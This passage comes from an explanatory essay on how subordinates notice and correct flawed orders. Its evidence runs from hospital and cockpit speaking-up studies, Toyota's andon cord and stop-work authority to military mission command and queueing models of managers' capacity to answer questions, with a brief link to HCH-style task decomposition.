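In *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, Rank and Jacobson (1977) ran a version of the experiment with Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. This time, only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Because the researchers changed both the drug and the opportunity to consult, we can't tell from the experiment how much each mattered, but both would plausibly help. A nurse who knows the normal dose of Valium doesn't have to trust the label over the doctor, and a colleague can confirm that the dose is too high. These nurses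 had no special training in assertiveness and refused because they were in a better position to judge the order.

### Does the training work?

Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*, put 40 trainee anaesthetists through two simulated operations in which a senior anaesthetist, a surgeon and a nurse each did something questionable. Between the operations, the trainees learned the two-challenge rule and how to phrase a challenge by saying what they had seen and why it worried them, then asking for the other person's view. The researchers scored each trainee's best challenge on a five-point scale that ran from saying nothing to stating the concern and inviting a reply. Scores improved for challenges to the two doctors but not to the nurse. However, the second operation came immediately after the lesson, and the trainees knew what the lesson had been about.

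*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) reports a more demanding trial, which randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to a short workshop on speaking up or to a control group. In a later simulation, the two groups did not differ significantly in how they spoke up. Experienced doctors may have firmer habits than trainees, or one workshop may be too little.

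The superior's behaviour can make a much larger difference, even without a course. In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar and colleagues randomly assigned 55 medical students to a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them from speaking up during a simulated operation. When the surgeon made a mistake, 82 percent of the encouraged students challenged it, compared with 30 percent of the discouraged students. The trial had no group with a neutral surgeon, so discouragement may account for part of the gap.

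Evidence that such training saves lives is thinner. In the best-known hospital study, Neily and colleagues (2010) compared surgical deaths at 74 US veterans' hospitals that had introduced team training with those at 34 that had not yet. Annual mortality fell by 18 percent in the first group and 7 percent in the second. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, and the programme included briefings and checklists as well as lessons in speaking up, so nobody can tell how many deaths were avoided because a nurse or junior doctor objected. According to an essay on PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, hospitals adopted several aviation methods quickly, but it is still unclear whether and how these make patients safer.

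In aviation, too, the evidence from outcomes is weak. *Speaking Up?* credits CRM with bringing South Korean airlines' crash rates down to those of countries with less deferential cultures. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the training from the effects of newer aircraft, better maintenance or changes in management. Fatal airline accidents are also so rare that an airline could train its crews very well or very badly for years without the difference showing in its accident record.

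### Warnings that captains heard

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, collected transcripts, mostly from cockpit voice recorders, of 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. They had assistants mark every remark that raised a hazard. In all but two accidents, someone in the flight crew had raised a hazard.

That result is weaker evidence against the idea that silence causes crashes than it first appears. The count covers captains as well as their juniors, and it includes remarks that challenge nobody, such as "lot of birds here". It also leaves out warnings that worked, because a flight that landed safely after the captain listened doesn't produce an accident transcript.

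Noort and colleagues also checked whether someone acted on each warning, agreed with it, dismissed it or ignored it within the next three turns of the conversation. On average the response was favourable. In 82 accidents it was never poor, but in 33 others the crew dismissed or ignored warnings repeatedly, up to 33 times in one case. Other crew members listened to junior officers less than to captains. Before one crash, a flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was flying too slowly, but the captain was preoccupied with finding a light near the runway ("Where's the strobe?"), and the aircraft stalled.

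Crews that listened poorly also raised fewer hazards, although listening accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation between accidents. After CRM appeared, replies to warnings became more favourable, but warnings became less frequent. Noort and colleagues suggest that crew members who get a proper answer the first time don't need to repeat the point. They found these changes only among airlines from countries with relatively little deference to authority, and they used the airline's country to judge deference because they didn't know the pilots' nationalities. On this evidence, CRM may have improved how captains listen more than it encouraged first officers to speak up.

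A first officer can learn three sentences in an afternoon, but it is harder to make sure that the captain has to act on them. An airline could require any captain who hears a doubt about the runway to stay put, or to stop if that is still safe, until the tower confirms that the runway is clear. The captain at Tenerife would then have had to ask the controller, who knew where the Pan Am plane was. The engineer could raise the doubt only because he had heard the radio exchange himself, rather than relying on the captain's account. The city's analyst may have no such source. If she has only the question about the depot fire, she may have no reason to say that she is concerned, even if she knows the script and the official she works for must answer every challenge.

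## What happens when any worker may stop the work?

At Tenerife, the flight engineer could voice a doubt, but the captain decided whether to carry on. Some workplaces let anyone interrupt the work. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who notices a problem can start a process that halts production unless someone fixes the problem first. In dangerous industries, many companies tell employees and contractors that they may stop any job they think is unsafe. Under both arrangements, the work can pause before the junior person has convinced a superior.

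### Pulling the cord at Toyota

The principle is older than Toyota's cars. An automatic loom that Sakichi Toyoda completed in 1924 could detect certain faults and stop itself instead of weaving bad cloth until somebody noticed. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) describes the same logic in the andon cord ("andon" is Japanese for "lamp"), the rope that runs above the workers' heads on an assembly line.

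A worker pulls the cord when she can't keep up, has a problem with a part, sees a defect or needs help for any other reason. According to The Systems Thinker (2010), a doubt about any step is enough reason to pull it. The pull lights her station's number on an overhead board and plays a tune, and her team leader comes over, usually within seconds.

Meanwhile the line keeps moving until the next "fixed position", the point where one complete job ends, and it doesn't stop at all if the leader has dealt with the problem by then. A Toyota booklet from 1992, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), says the delay gives the leader time to solve the problem and keeps the stations in step if the line does halt. Liker and Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, as Lean Blog (2026) reports it, puts the delay at roughly 5 to 30 seconds, while The Systems Thinker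 allows about a minute. The length presumably depends on how much of the job is left when the worker pulls the cord.

If the leader can't fix the problem in time, the line stops and the problem moves up the hierarchy, sometimes as far as the plant manager. For each call, the leader also works through what Toyota calls the "five whys", asking why the fault occurred, then why that cause arose, and so on until the answer is something the plant can change. The team might find, for example, that a worker keeps running out of time on one bolt because a parts bin is badly placed.

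Workers call for help very often. Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* cites a virtual tour by Toyota's Kentucky plant, which gave an average of 5,000 pulls a day. The plant was building 2,000 vehicles a day, so that is 2.5 pulls per vehicle. Miller had no figure for how often the lines stopped, but they must have stopped far less often, because a one-minute stop for every pull would have added up to more than 83 hours a day. Mark Graban, a consultant who writes Lean Blog, toured another Toyota plant and saw frequent calls but only one stop, though he warns in *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) against treating one visit as a measured rate.

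### Calling for help without halting everything

A pull calls the team leader to help, and the line stops if the problem remains unsolved. The worker therefore only has to judge whether her problem is worth a visit from her team leader, not whether it is worth halting a factory. In most offices, the default is for work to carry on even when a superior ignores a concern.

The cord also removes some of the difficulties that office workers and first officers have with speaking up. Pulling it takes one movement and no explanation, so a worker can't soften the message into a hint. The call goes to a particular person, who has to come. Each station has its own number, which makes it harder to leave the problem to a colleague, as employees in Hussain and colleagues' studies did when everyone knew about a problem.

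Graban argues that the rope alone doesn't make it easy to call for help. A worker who pulls it draws attention to himself immediately, while a defect he lets through turns up later, somewhere else, and isn't traced to anyone. Whether calling is easy depends, in his view, on how the leader behaves on arrival, especially when the worker has raised a second false alarm in a row. Healthcare students he took to Toyota's San Antonio plant were impressed that the leader was "helping, not yelling", as Lean Blog (2014) puts it.

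According to Graban, many companies have copied the procedure without that behaviour, and their workers mostly keep quiet. He suggests asking whether anyone has used the stop signal in the past month and what happened to them afterwards. He gives no counts from plants where the cord goes unused, so his claim rests on his experience as a consultant. It fits the trial by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, in which the surgeon's manner strongly affected how many students challenged a mistake. A plant also needs enough team leaders to answer thousands of calls a day, which is expensive.

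### Stop-work authority

Stop-work authority is the right of workers to halt a job they believe is unsafe until someone has investigated and dealt with the danger. It is common in oil, chemicals and construction, where a mistake can kill people who had no part in it.

BP and its contractors Transocean and Halliburton each had a stop-work programme, but these did not prevent the Deepwater Horizon disaster. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped uncontrollably from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the explosion and fire killed 11 people on the drilling rig. The official investigators, whose findings EHS Today reported in *Deepwater Horizon*, listed the crew's failure to stop work after multiple hazards and warnings as a contributing cause. But they found no evidence that crew members knew about the multiple anomalies of the last two days. A worker who knows of only one odd reading may have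 no reason to stop the work.

There was also pressure to carry on. The well was $58.34 million over its original budget, and testimony from BP's John Guide suggested that his success in cutting costs was part of his performance evaluation.

US regulators later required stop-work authority offshore. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, requires companies to have procedures that "grant all personnel the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal," to stop work or turn down a task when danger is imminent. Danger here means anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Companies must also train new staff in the procedures and review them at safety meetings.

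This is a much higher threshold than a doubt about a bolt, but other US workers have an even narrower right. NIST, the federal standards institute, tells its staff that general safety law lets them refuse a task if they reasonably and genuinely believe it would expose them to death or serious injury, and if their superiors have failed to remove the danger when asked. Trade unions have negotiated broader rights. The United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) reprints the union's agreement with a refinery in Delaware City, which covers any job that an employee believes in good faith to be unsafe.

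| Arrangement | What entitles a worker to act | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota's cord | Falling behind, a suspected defect or any doubt | The team leader comes, and the line stops if the problem outlasts the job in progress |
| US offshore rule | Imminent danger of death, serious harm or significant environmental damage | Work stops until the person with ultimate authority on site finds no danger |
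| General US right to refuse | Reasonable belief in a risk of death or serious injury, after asking superiors to remove it | The worker declines the task |
| Delaware City agreement | Good-faith belief that the job is unsafe or breaks a safety rule | A supervisor reviews the job with the worker, and more senior people step in if they can't settle it |

Only Toyota's arrangement has a stage between carrying on and stopping. The Delaware City agreement partly makes up for lacking one by protecting workers from losing pay, seniority or benefits for refusing a job, even if the danger turns out not to exist.

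The offshore rule is meant to protect workers, but the word "responsibility" in it can harm them, because a worker who has a duty to stop unsafe work is easier to blame for an accident he did not stop. The United Steelworkers want agreements to forbid this kind of blame.

### What workers do in practice

There is little research on how people use this authority. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) reports on ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. It concludes that stopping depends on the procedural, social and technical circumstances as well as on a worker's willingness. Workers worried about how others would react and about their job security, and they disagreed about what was risky. A written policy helped because they could give it as their reason for stopping. They also described several ways of stopping,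 including transferring the job to somebody else.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports that repair crews at a water company frequently handed over jobs. Havinga spent three months at the company and rode along with six crews, made up of ten operators. He counted a stop whenever a crew decided, or considered deciding, not to finish a job at the assigned time with its usual members. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half of their jobs, sometimes after only looking at the site. Two-person crews with an excavator did so less often, but still more than once a week on average.

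Crews handed over a job because it needed different equipment or more people, because it would outlast their shift, or because it would cut off many customers' water around dinner time. Few of these reasons are purely about safety, so "almost half" doesn't mean that half of the jobs were dangerous. But handing over often made the work safer, since the next crew would come with better tools or more people. The operators didn't regard these as safety decisions, which may be why studies that ask people to recall stopping work for safety collect more accounts of confrontations.

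Many of the jobs were also ill-posed subtasks. Members of the public reported leaks without knowing what they were looking at, and some reports were so vague that the dispatch office expected the first crew only to find out what the job required. That crew then returned the job with a note of what the next crew would need. Operators did not have to justify returning a job, and doing so didn't make them stand out. One operator told Havinga, "Zero harm is a motto. It's just a thing that people say." But in that operator's experience, colleagues took it seriously when someone stopped and asked for help.

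Crews hardly used the formal route for stopping work. They had to complete a checklist before common hazardous jobs, and in principle they had to cancel the job if they could not meet an item. Operators in all but one of the crews said that at least one item on that day's lists was impossible. Some ticked it anyway, some left it blank and some put a cross beside it, but they kept working because the next crew would have had the same tools and checklist. Havinga saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once, when the site turned out to be inside a rail corridor. The operator knew without opening the checklist that he needed a railway observer, and he asked for one.

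The crews stopped readily when stopping would lead to a better way of doing the job. They carried on when it would not, when the job was urgent and no other crew was free, or when stopping would leave an open hole in the street. This is sensible for each job, but it leaves faulty instructions uncorrected. Crews worked around the checklist items they thought impossible, so the company could easily have gone on believing that its checklists were fine. Toyota's search for causes is meant to catch this sort of fault.

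Evidence from one water company can't show how common such handovers are elsewhere. In the Safety of Work podcast episode *How are stop work decisions made?*, Havinga agrees that there are probably many difficult stop-work decisions too. His host David Provan, who worked on the focus-group study, mentions a pilot who has to tell 300 passengers that the flight will not leave, and nobody can quietly hand that job to a better-equipped crew.

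### Too many stops, or too few?

Managers fear that people will stop work for no good reason. Cathie Furman, head of quality at Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle, recalled that when the hospital decided to copy Toyota, the worry was "that we would never get the line started again". The hospital still required staff to report anything that might harm a patient, and *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) describes how they had to "stop the line" at once. According to Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, the hospital's leader, Gary Kaplan, asked executives to drop whatever they were doing and respond to these patient safety alerts themselves.

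Staff reported the 50,000th alert in September 2014. By the end of that year they averaged a record 879, apparently per month, and the hospital wanted 1,000 a month, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Embedding a System to Protect Patient Safety*. The hospital probably wouldn't have wanted more alerts if they were paralysing its work. But the figures come from the hospital's own institute, and they count reports, which staff could make by phone or online. They don't show how many alerts interrupted treatment, how many were false alarms or how many patients they protected.

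The Kentucky plant built 2,000 vehicles a day with 5,000 daily pulls, which is better evidence that frequent calls needn't stop production. But that depends on the delay between the call and the stop. A refinery can't always allow the same delay, and shutting down a major unit is expensive. The fear of needless stoppages is therefore more reasonable there, although it may also be why workers so rarely stop anything.

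The more common problem seems to be that workers don't stop the work when they should. The United Steelworkers say workers in many plants are extremely reluctant to stop a job because they fear retaliation, expect management to do nothing, or think the decision is someone else's. The union has an interest in stronger agreements, but Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* reports similar fears, and adds that workers know a slowdown in one department would force another to speed up. Neither source measures how often workers see a danger and keep working.

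Even a successful stop can be unpleasant for the worker. At KiwiRail, New Zealand's state railway, a worker stopped a job by raising a red card, which the rail union had created for that purpose. Safeguard's *Finding your voice* reports that the project manager immediately challenged him. Senior executives later took the worker's side and invited him to speak to them, which may well encourage the next person to stop a job.

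The city could give its analysts something like a cord. An analyst who doesn't know which bus price to report would press a button, and the official would have to reply within the hour or the question would lapse. This would help with the ambiguous question, because the analyst can see that something is missing, pressing the button takes almost no effort and a reply is certain. It would not help with the question about cost per seat. A Toyota worker can see when something is wrong because she knows what the finished job should look like and how many seconds it should take. The analyst has no such standard for a clearly worded question, so she won't press the button unless somebody tells her what the figure is for.

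## Does knowing the purpose of an order help a subordinate correct it?

Armies try to tell subordinates a task's purpose because an order that was sensible when given can be useless an hour later, when the officer carrying it out may be unable to ask for a new one. Under mission command, a superior states the task and its purpose and leaves most of the method to the subordinate. If the task stops serving the purpose, the subordinate may change it, and sometimes must. This goes further than challenging a captain or pulling a cord, because the subordinate corrects the order herself.

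### From Moltke to the US Army

Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, believed that no plan could be relied on after the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to give only the most essential orders and to leave tactical details to officers on the spot.

The German word for this approach, *Auftragstaktik*, appeared only in the 1890s, but David Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* traces the idea to an 1858 royal order for Prussian generals to resist premature interference by superiors. One Prussian prince liked to tell how a general rebuked a staff officer for calmly carrying out an order, telling him that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey. Many officers disliked the idea and feared that independent units would no longer fight together. The army committed itself to the approach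 in its 1888 field manual, but the argument continued into the next century.

The US Army added "commander's intent" to its doctrine in 1982. The Army's current manual, *Mission Command* (2019), defines this as a "clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the desired end state, the conditions the commander wants when the operation ends. It should fit into a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. Commanders should write it themselves and, if possible, deliver it in person so that listeners can clear up any doubts at once.

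### When events overtake an order

Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge with her company until 18:00. The order says this is to buy time for another unit to set up a defence around the provincial capital, so that the enemy can't seize it (a purpose adapted from a sample in the US Army's *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose*). At 14:00 her scouts report that the enemy has found a ford upstream and is advancing on the capital without going near the bridge.

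The captain can still hold the bridge as ordered, but doing so is now easy and worthless because nobody is attacking it. Knowing the order's purpose helps her see that she should turn to the column coming from the ford, which she could delay by moving most of her company to block its road. Knowing the purpose would also help her respond to other surprises.

| What happens | What the literal task requires | What the purpose suggests |
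|---|---|---|
| The enemy crosses at the ford | Stay at the bridge | Delay the enemy on the other road |
| The other unit finishes its defence at 15:00 | Hold until 18:00 | Ask to withdraw before losing more soldiers |
| Headquarters sends the other unit elsewhere | Hold until 18:00 | Ask how to protect the city now, which may mean holding for longer |

In the last case there is no longer a unit to buy time for, so the captain has to rely on the larger aim of protecting the city. This is partly why the US Army wants subordinates to understand the intent of the commander two levels up.

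*Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015) describes the German army's test for a fundamental change in the situation, which is whether the commander would have given the same mission had he known how things would develop. At the ford, the answer is clearly no. But German doctrine lets the captain depart from her mission only if the matter is urgent and she can't get or wait for a new decision, and she must report what she has done as soon as possible. The same test would work on a question that was bad from the start. For example, an analyst could consider whether the transport official would have asked how much maintenance costs rose after the depot fire had the official known there was no fire.

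The US Army also expects subordinates to call first if they have time. With a working radio, the captain would report the ford and recommend the move. If she can't decide whether to call or to seize a fleeting opportunity, she should act, provided she stays within the intent. She must also weigh the benefit against the risk of disrupting coordination with other units. For example, a supply convoy might be due to cross the bridge at 16:00, and she couldn't learn that from the stated purpose.

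The manual's real example is the Allied landing in Sicily in July 1943. Some 3,400 American paratroopers were supposed to form a buffer ahead of the troops landing by sea, but winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones. Small groups cut communications, set up roadblocks and attacked any enemy forces they found, and some German reports overstated their numbers tenfold. The paratroopers could no longer carry out their assigned tasks, but they could still keep the defenders busy. The account comes from a popular military website and was chosen because the operation succeeded, so it illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

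### Saying the order back

A stated purpose doesn't help a subordinate who has misunderstood it, so armies have subordinates explain their orders back to the commander before they act. *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, from a US Army newsletter of the late 1990s, distinguishes two such exchanges. In a confirmation brief, immediately after receiving an order, the subordinate explains how she understands the commander's intent, her task and its purpose, and how her unit's mission connects to those of other units. In a backbrief, during planning, she explains how she intends to do the job.

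The US Army reprints letters that show an early version of this practice. In April 1864, Ulysses Grant asked William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied within days, restating the aim and promising to keep the Confederates too busy to send troops against Grant. Grant could then see that Sherman understood how his campaign fitted with the others.

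Office workers hesitate to ask clarifying questions, but every subordinate has to give these briefs, whether or not they have noticed a problem. Nobody looks slow or difficult for doing it. The briefs can also expose the commander's mistakes. In Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a commander explains that confirmation briefs help him find gaps in the plan and places where it conflicts with his subordinates' plans. The US Army's *FM 6-0* (2014), since replaced, calls a full rehearsal the final opportunity for subordinates to fix unresolved problems.

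In the invented city, a confirmation brief would quickly settle which bus price the official wanted. The analyst would say, "I'll find the purchase price," and the official would reply that the council needed the lifetime cost. The brief would be less likely to correct the question about the fire, because if both of them believe the fire happened, the official will approve the question when the analyst repeats it. The question about cost per seat would also go uncorrected unless somebody present knew about the grid connection, which is a good reason to include several people in these briefings.

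### Shattuck's experiment

In a study published in 2000, Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught at West Point, tested whether subordinates who know the commander's intent make the decisions the commander would want. Four active-duty battalion commanders received an order, based on a real training scenario, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. Each had a week to write a battalion order, including a statement of intent, for four company commanders. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to their battalion commander. They thought the exercise was practice in writing orders.

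An investigator then invented two unexpected situations for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their own missions but could still serve the battalion's larger aims. In the other, the companies had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The intent statements contained enough information to guide them in both cases. The battalion commanders predicted what each company commander would do, and later compared their predictions with the company commanders' decisions.

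Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, making 32 decisions in all. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of these, or 53 percent, matched their intent. Shattuck thought this count was too generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected decision by luck. In three others, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because his subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, only 11 decisions matched, or 34 percent.

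That is a poor result for officers who had studied the order for a week and briefed their plans back. The backbrief may have helped so little because it dealt with the battle everyone expected. An intent statement matters most when the plan fails, but by then circumstances have changed, and the subordinate has to work out what the statement means in the new ones. Shattuck noted that army schools gave officers practice in writing intent statements but almost none in interpreting other people's.

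The company commanders who matched their superior's intent usually began by establishing where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who didn't match it generally never mentioned the statement. Some misread the information they had, and a few refused to act until they had more. One wanted to reposition his company when there was no time, and the enemy would have hit its flank as it moved. Others kept to the literal terms of their assigned mission even though events nearby had put the larger plan in danger.

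The experiment had no comparison group without intent statements, so we can't tell whether 34 percent is better than the company commanders would have managed with the task alone. The more successful ones may have succeeded because they were better officers, who also happened to read orders carefully. Shattuck also measured agreement with the battalion commander, who could have been wrong. But the experiment counts against the idea that a subordinate will use a purpose just because it is in the order.

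As a remedy, Shattuck proposed turning the experiment into training. The commander and each subordinate would be filmed separately as they reasoned aloud about several unexpected events, then watch the recordings together and discuss where their thinking differed. He predicted a dramatic improvement but reported no trial of the method.

### What commanders write, and what they allow

Some intent statements give a subordinate little useful information. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 of them, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. One brigade commander was proud of a long statement that mostly told each unit how to fight. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, he replied with some irritation that if the battalion didn't get this right, another task force would "not be able to get through". Shattuck thought this answer, which the brigade commander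 gave only when asked, was arguably a clearer statement of intent than the written one.

The problem has persisted. In Military Times' *Headed to a combat training center* (2022), Captain David Conser, who helped train units in Germany, complained that leaders at every level failed to make the commander's intent clear. He gave no figures, and training centre staff see units at their most strained.

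Even a clear purpose is of limited use if superiors punish people for acting on it. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*. He saw a gap between how it should work and how it did. Student research projects at the Army War College blamed the bureaucracy of life on base for inhibiting mission command, according to the college's publication War Room. An officer who needs approval for every small decision in peacetime gets little practice for changing orders in war.

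The German record also falls short of its reputation. Stahel relies on Marco Sigg's study of three German divisions in the Second World War, which found little independent action at the lower levels. Radio and commanders who led from the front left little need for it. A 1944 training document put adherence to orders at 95 percent. The three divisions were mostly defending, so junior officers may have had more freedom elsewhere.

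Senior commanders had the opposite fault and often went well beyond their orders, out of ambition or rivalry. Some claimed to be following an order "to destroy the enemy", which is broad enough to excuse almost anything. A purpose has to rule some actions out to guide a subordinate.

Too much independence can also leave units working at cross purposes. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his commanders a target, a route and a deadline, and told them not to signal for more men or weapons. Once, a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. All three knew the goal, but their commanders had not coordinated their movements.

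### How much of the work does shared history do?

Mission command has always depended on more than a stated purpose. In Stahel's view, Prussian officers' similar training and traditions settled much of their thinking in advance. The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* argues that officer education and command culture must change together. The US Army lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding alongside commander's intent as principles of mission command, and warns that trust and understanding take time to build.

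It is less clear that the two people need to know each other well. Shattuck's company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and longer service did not seem to make their decisions more likely to match. But with only 16 company commanders, he could easily have missed a moderate effect. Shared vocabulary mattered in at least some cases, because a battalion commander and a company commander who understood "delay" differently could read the same order and choose different actions. The US Army relies on common doctrine and education to let hastily assembled units work together, which suggests that strangers can cooperate if they have learned the same terms.

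By that standard, a copy of Hugh in HCH is unusually well placed. It has never worked with its parent, but the two share vocabulary, training and judgement more completely than any two officers do. A sentence stating the purpose of its subtask might supply much of what it lacks, if the tree's limits allow one to be passed down. One of Ought's human workers, who may never have met the person who wrote the question, would have to guess more of what the sentence meant.

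Now suppose the transport official tells an analyst who started this morning, "We need the cost per seat because the council wants to run 200 electric buses from the depot." She can now work out that the cheapest bus is useless if the depot can't charge it, so she has a reason to ask whether it can. But she still doesn't know how many buses the grid connection can charge, whether another analyst is already looking into it, or whether this official would welcome a reply about the grid from someone who was asked for the cost per seat.

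## How many questions can a manager answer?

An analyst who knows why the official wants a figure has more reason to ask about it, and every question takes some of the official's time. This hardly matters with six analysts, but with sixty, even an official who welcomes questions could spend all day replying and still leave people waiting.

### Galbraith's overloaded managers

The organisation theorist Jay Galbraith gave an influential account of this limit in *Organization Design* (1974). He defined uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organisation already has. When the gap is wider, people have to gather and share more information while they work.

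When work is predictable, rules can settle most matters in advance. If the city has a rule that "cost" always means lifetime cost, nobody needs to ask the official which bus price to report. When no rule fits, the analyst takes the case to her superior, who decides it or passes it further up. Sending managers only these cases is called management by exception, and it works well while exceptions are rare. A firm can keep them rare for longer by setting targets and letting people choose how to meet them, much as mission command does. But as uncertainty grows, the rules and targets cover fewer cases, and senior managers can't keep up with the rest.

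Galbraith described four remedies, two of which reduce how much information managers have to handle. The first is slack, meaning spare time, money or stock. If the council allows eight months for a six-month study, an analyst who reported the wrong price can redo the work without the official having to move everyone else's deadlines. The second is to create self-contained units. The city could give one team all the work on the first 20 electric buses, including buying, charging and driver training. The person comparing buses would then work beside the person who knows about the grid connection, and would probably never be asked for the cost per seat. Slack takes extra time or money, and self-contained units need their own specialists, some of whom will be idle at times.

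The other two remedies help the organisation handle more information. It can invest in information systems, such as a database that shows the official every depot's charging capacity without a phone call. Or it can encourage sideways contact, so that two analysts settle a matter between themselves. When Boeing had coordination problems and too much information to handle, it relied on sideways contact. In Galbraith's account, quoted in Patacconi (2009), the company put more resources into liaison roles and task forces, which spread influence for a while but left the specialist departments dominant.

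According to Galbraith, a firm that chooses none of these remedies will end up with slack anyway, in the form of work that is late, over budget or below standard.

But more information does not resolve every kind of confusion. Daft and Lengel (1986) distinguish uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from "equivocality", where people can read the same situation in conflicting ways. An analyst could look up both the purchase price and the lifetime cost of a bus in the database, but she would still have to find out which one the official meant.

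### Garicano's model

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano built a mathematical model of management by exception. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) describes the model and later work. In the model, workers meet a stream of problems, solve those they have learned to solve and refer the rest to a manager. Both learning and the manager's time are expensive.

Let F be the share of problems that a worker can solve, so that she refers a share 1 − F. Let h be the time a manager spends on each referral, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on each problem. A manager with n workers then spends hn(1 − F) of her time answering them. She has only one unit of time, so the most workers she can support is

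n = 1/(h(1 − F)).

Suppose each task takes an analyst an hour and each question takes the official six minutes, so h = 0.1. If analysts refer 20 percent of their tasks, one official can support 50 analysts. If they refer 50 percent, one official can support only 20. The city could therefore need two and a half times as many officials for the same number of analysts during a run of badly written assignments.

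Garicano also showed why workers should learn the common problems and managers the rare ones. Suppose the official knows how to solve a common problem and the analysts know how to solve a rare one that is equally hard to learn. If they swap what they know, training costs the same and the office can solve the same problems, but the analysts ask fewer questions.

How much the analysts should learn depends on the price of the official's time. If that time costs the city $100 an hour, each six-minute answer costs $10. A question that each analyst would otherwise ask 30 times a year uses up $300 of the official's time per analyst, so a $200 course that lets analysts answer it themselves pays for itself within a year. The course would not pay within a year if the question came up only five times. (Whether an analyst should ask or guess on a particular occasion is a separate calculation.)

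In this model, a worker always recognises a problem she can't solve, even though she doesn't know who can. The question about the depot fire doesn't fit, because an analyst who believes the fire happened thinks she has solved it. Suppose 20 percent of assignments need correcting and analysts notice only half of those. They refer 10 percent of assignments, and by the formula the official can support 100 people instead of 50. The office looks more efficient because half of its faulty assignments go through unchallenged.

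In the model, knowledge can only reduce the number of questions workers ask. When a subtask is ill-posed, knowledge can also raise new ones. The analyst who learns that the council wants to charge 200 buses at one depot now has a question about the grid she would not have thought of before. Training people to spot bad assignments, or telling them what the work is for, may add to a manager's load before it saves any work.

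### Waiting for an answer

Garicano's formula gives the number of workers who would keep a manager busy every minute. In practice her team would have to be smaller, because questions don't arrive evenly spaced. Three may come at once, followed by none for half an hour, and she can't use that half-hour to get ahead on later questions.

The simplest model of a queue has one manager who answers questions in order. The questions arrive at random, and the time each answer takes varies randomly around an average s. If u is the manager's load, meaning the fraction of her time that answering takes up, the average time between asking a question and having the answer is

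s/(1 − u).

If the official takes six minutes to answer each question, and each analyst asks about one hourly task in five, this gives the following figures.

| Analysts | Questions an hour | Official's load | Average time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 40 | 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 45 | 9 | 90% | 60 minutes |
| 48 | 9.6 | 96% | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 50 | 10 | 100% | Grows without limit |

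Going from 45 analysts to 48 adds an hour and a half to everybody's wait. At 90 percent load, the official has only six spare minutes an hour to work off a backlog, so a burst of questions in the morning can still cause delays in the afternoon.

The formula assumes that analysts do other work while they wait, and so keep sending questions at the same rate. If they stop work instead, the queue can't grow forever, but the city pays them to wait. Waits are shorter when answer times vary less. If every answer took exactly six minutes, the average wait before the official starts on a question would fall from 54 minutes to 27 at 90 percent load. The questions that take longest to answer, such as why the plan ignores the grid, would make answer times uneven.

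So managers need spare time to answer quickly. Toyota's team leaders usually reach a worker within seconds of her pulling the cord, which they could hardly do if earlier calls took up 90 percent of their day. If an office tells staff to ask whenever they are in doubt but keeps its managers fully occupied, answers will be slow, and staff may well go back to guessing.

Extra layers of management relieve the person at the top, but each layer adds its own delay. Suppose 1,000 analysts refer 20 percent of their tasks to managers, who can handle three-quarters of them, leaving 5 percent for directors. Garicano's formula gives a minimum of 20 managers and five directors. But if each layer takes six minutes per question and runs at 90 percent load, a question that only a director can answer takes about two hours. *Queues and Hierarchies* (2001) analyses this trade-off and works out the best hierarchy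 when unskilled workers can handle most tasks cheaply but hard ones have to pass through several layers.

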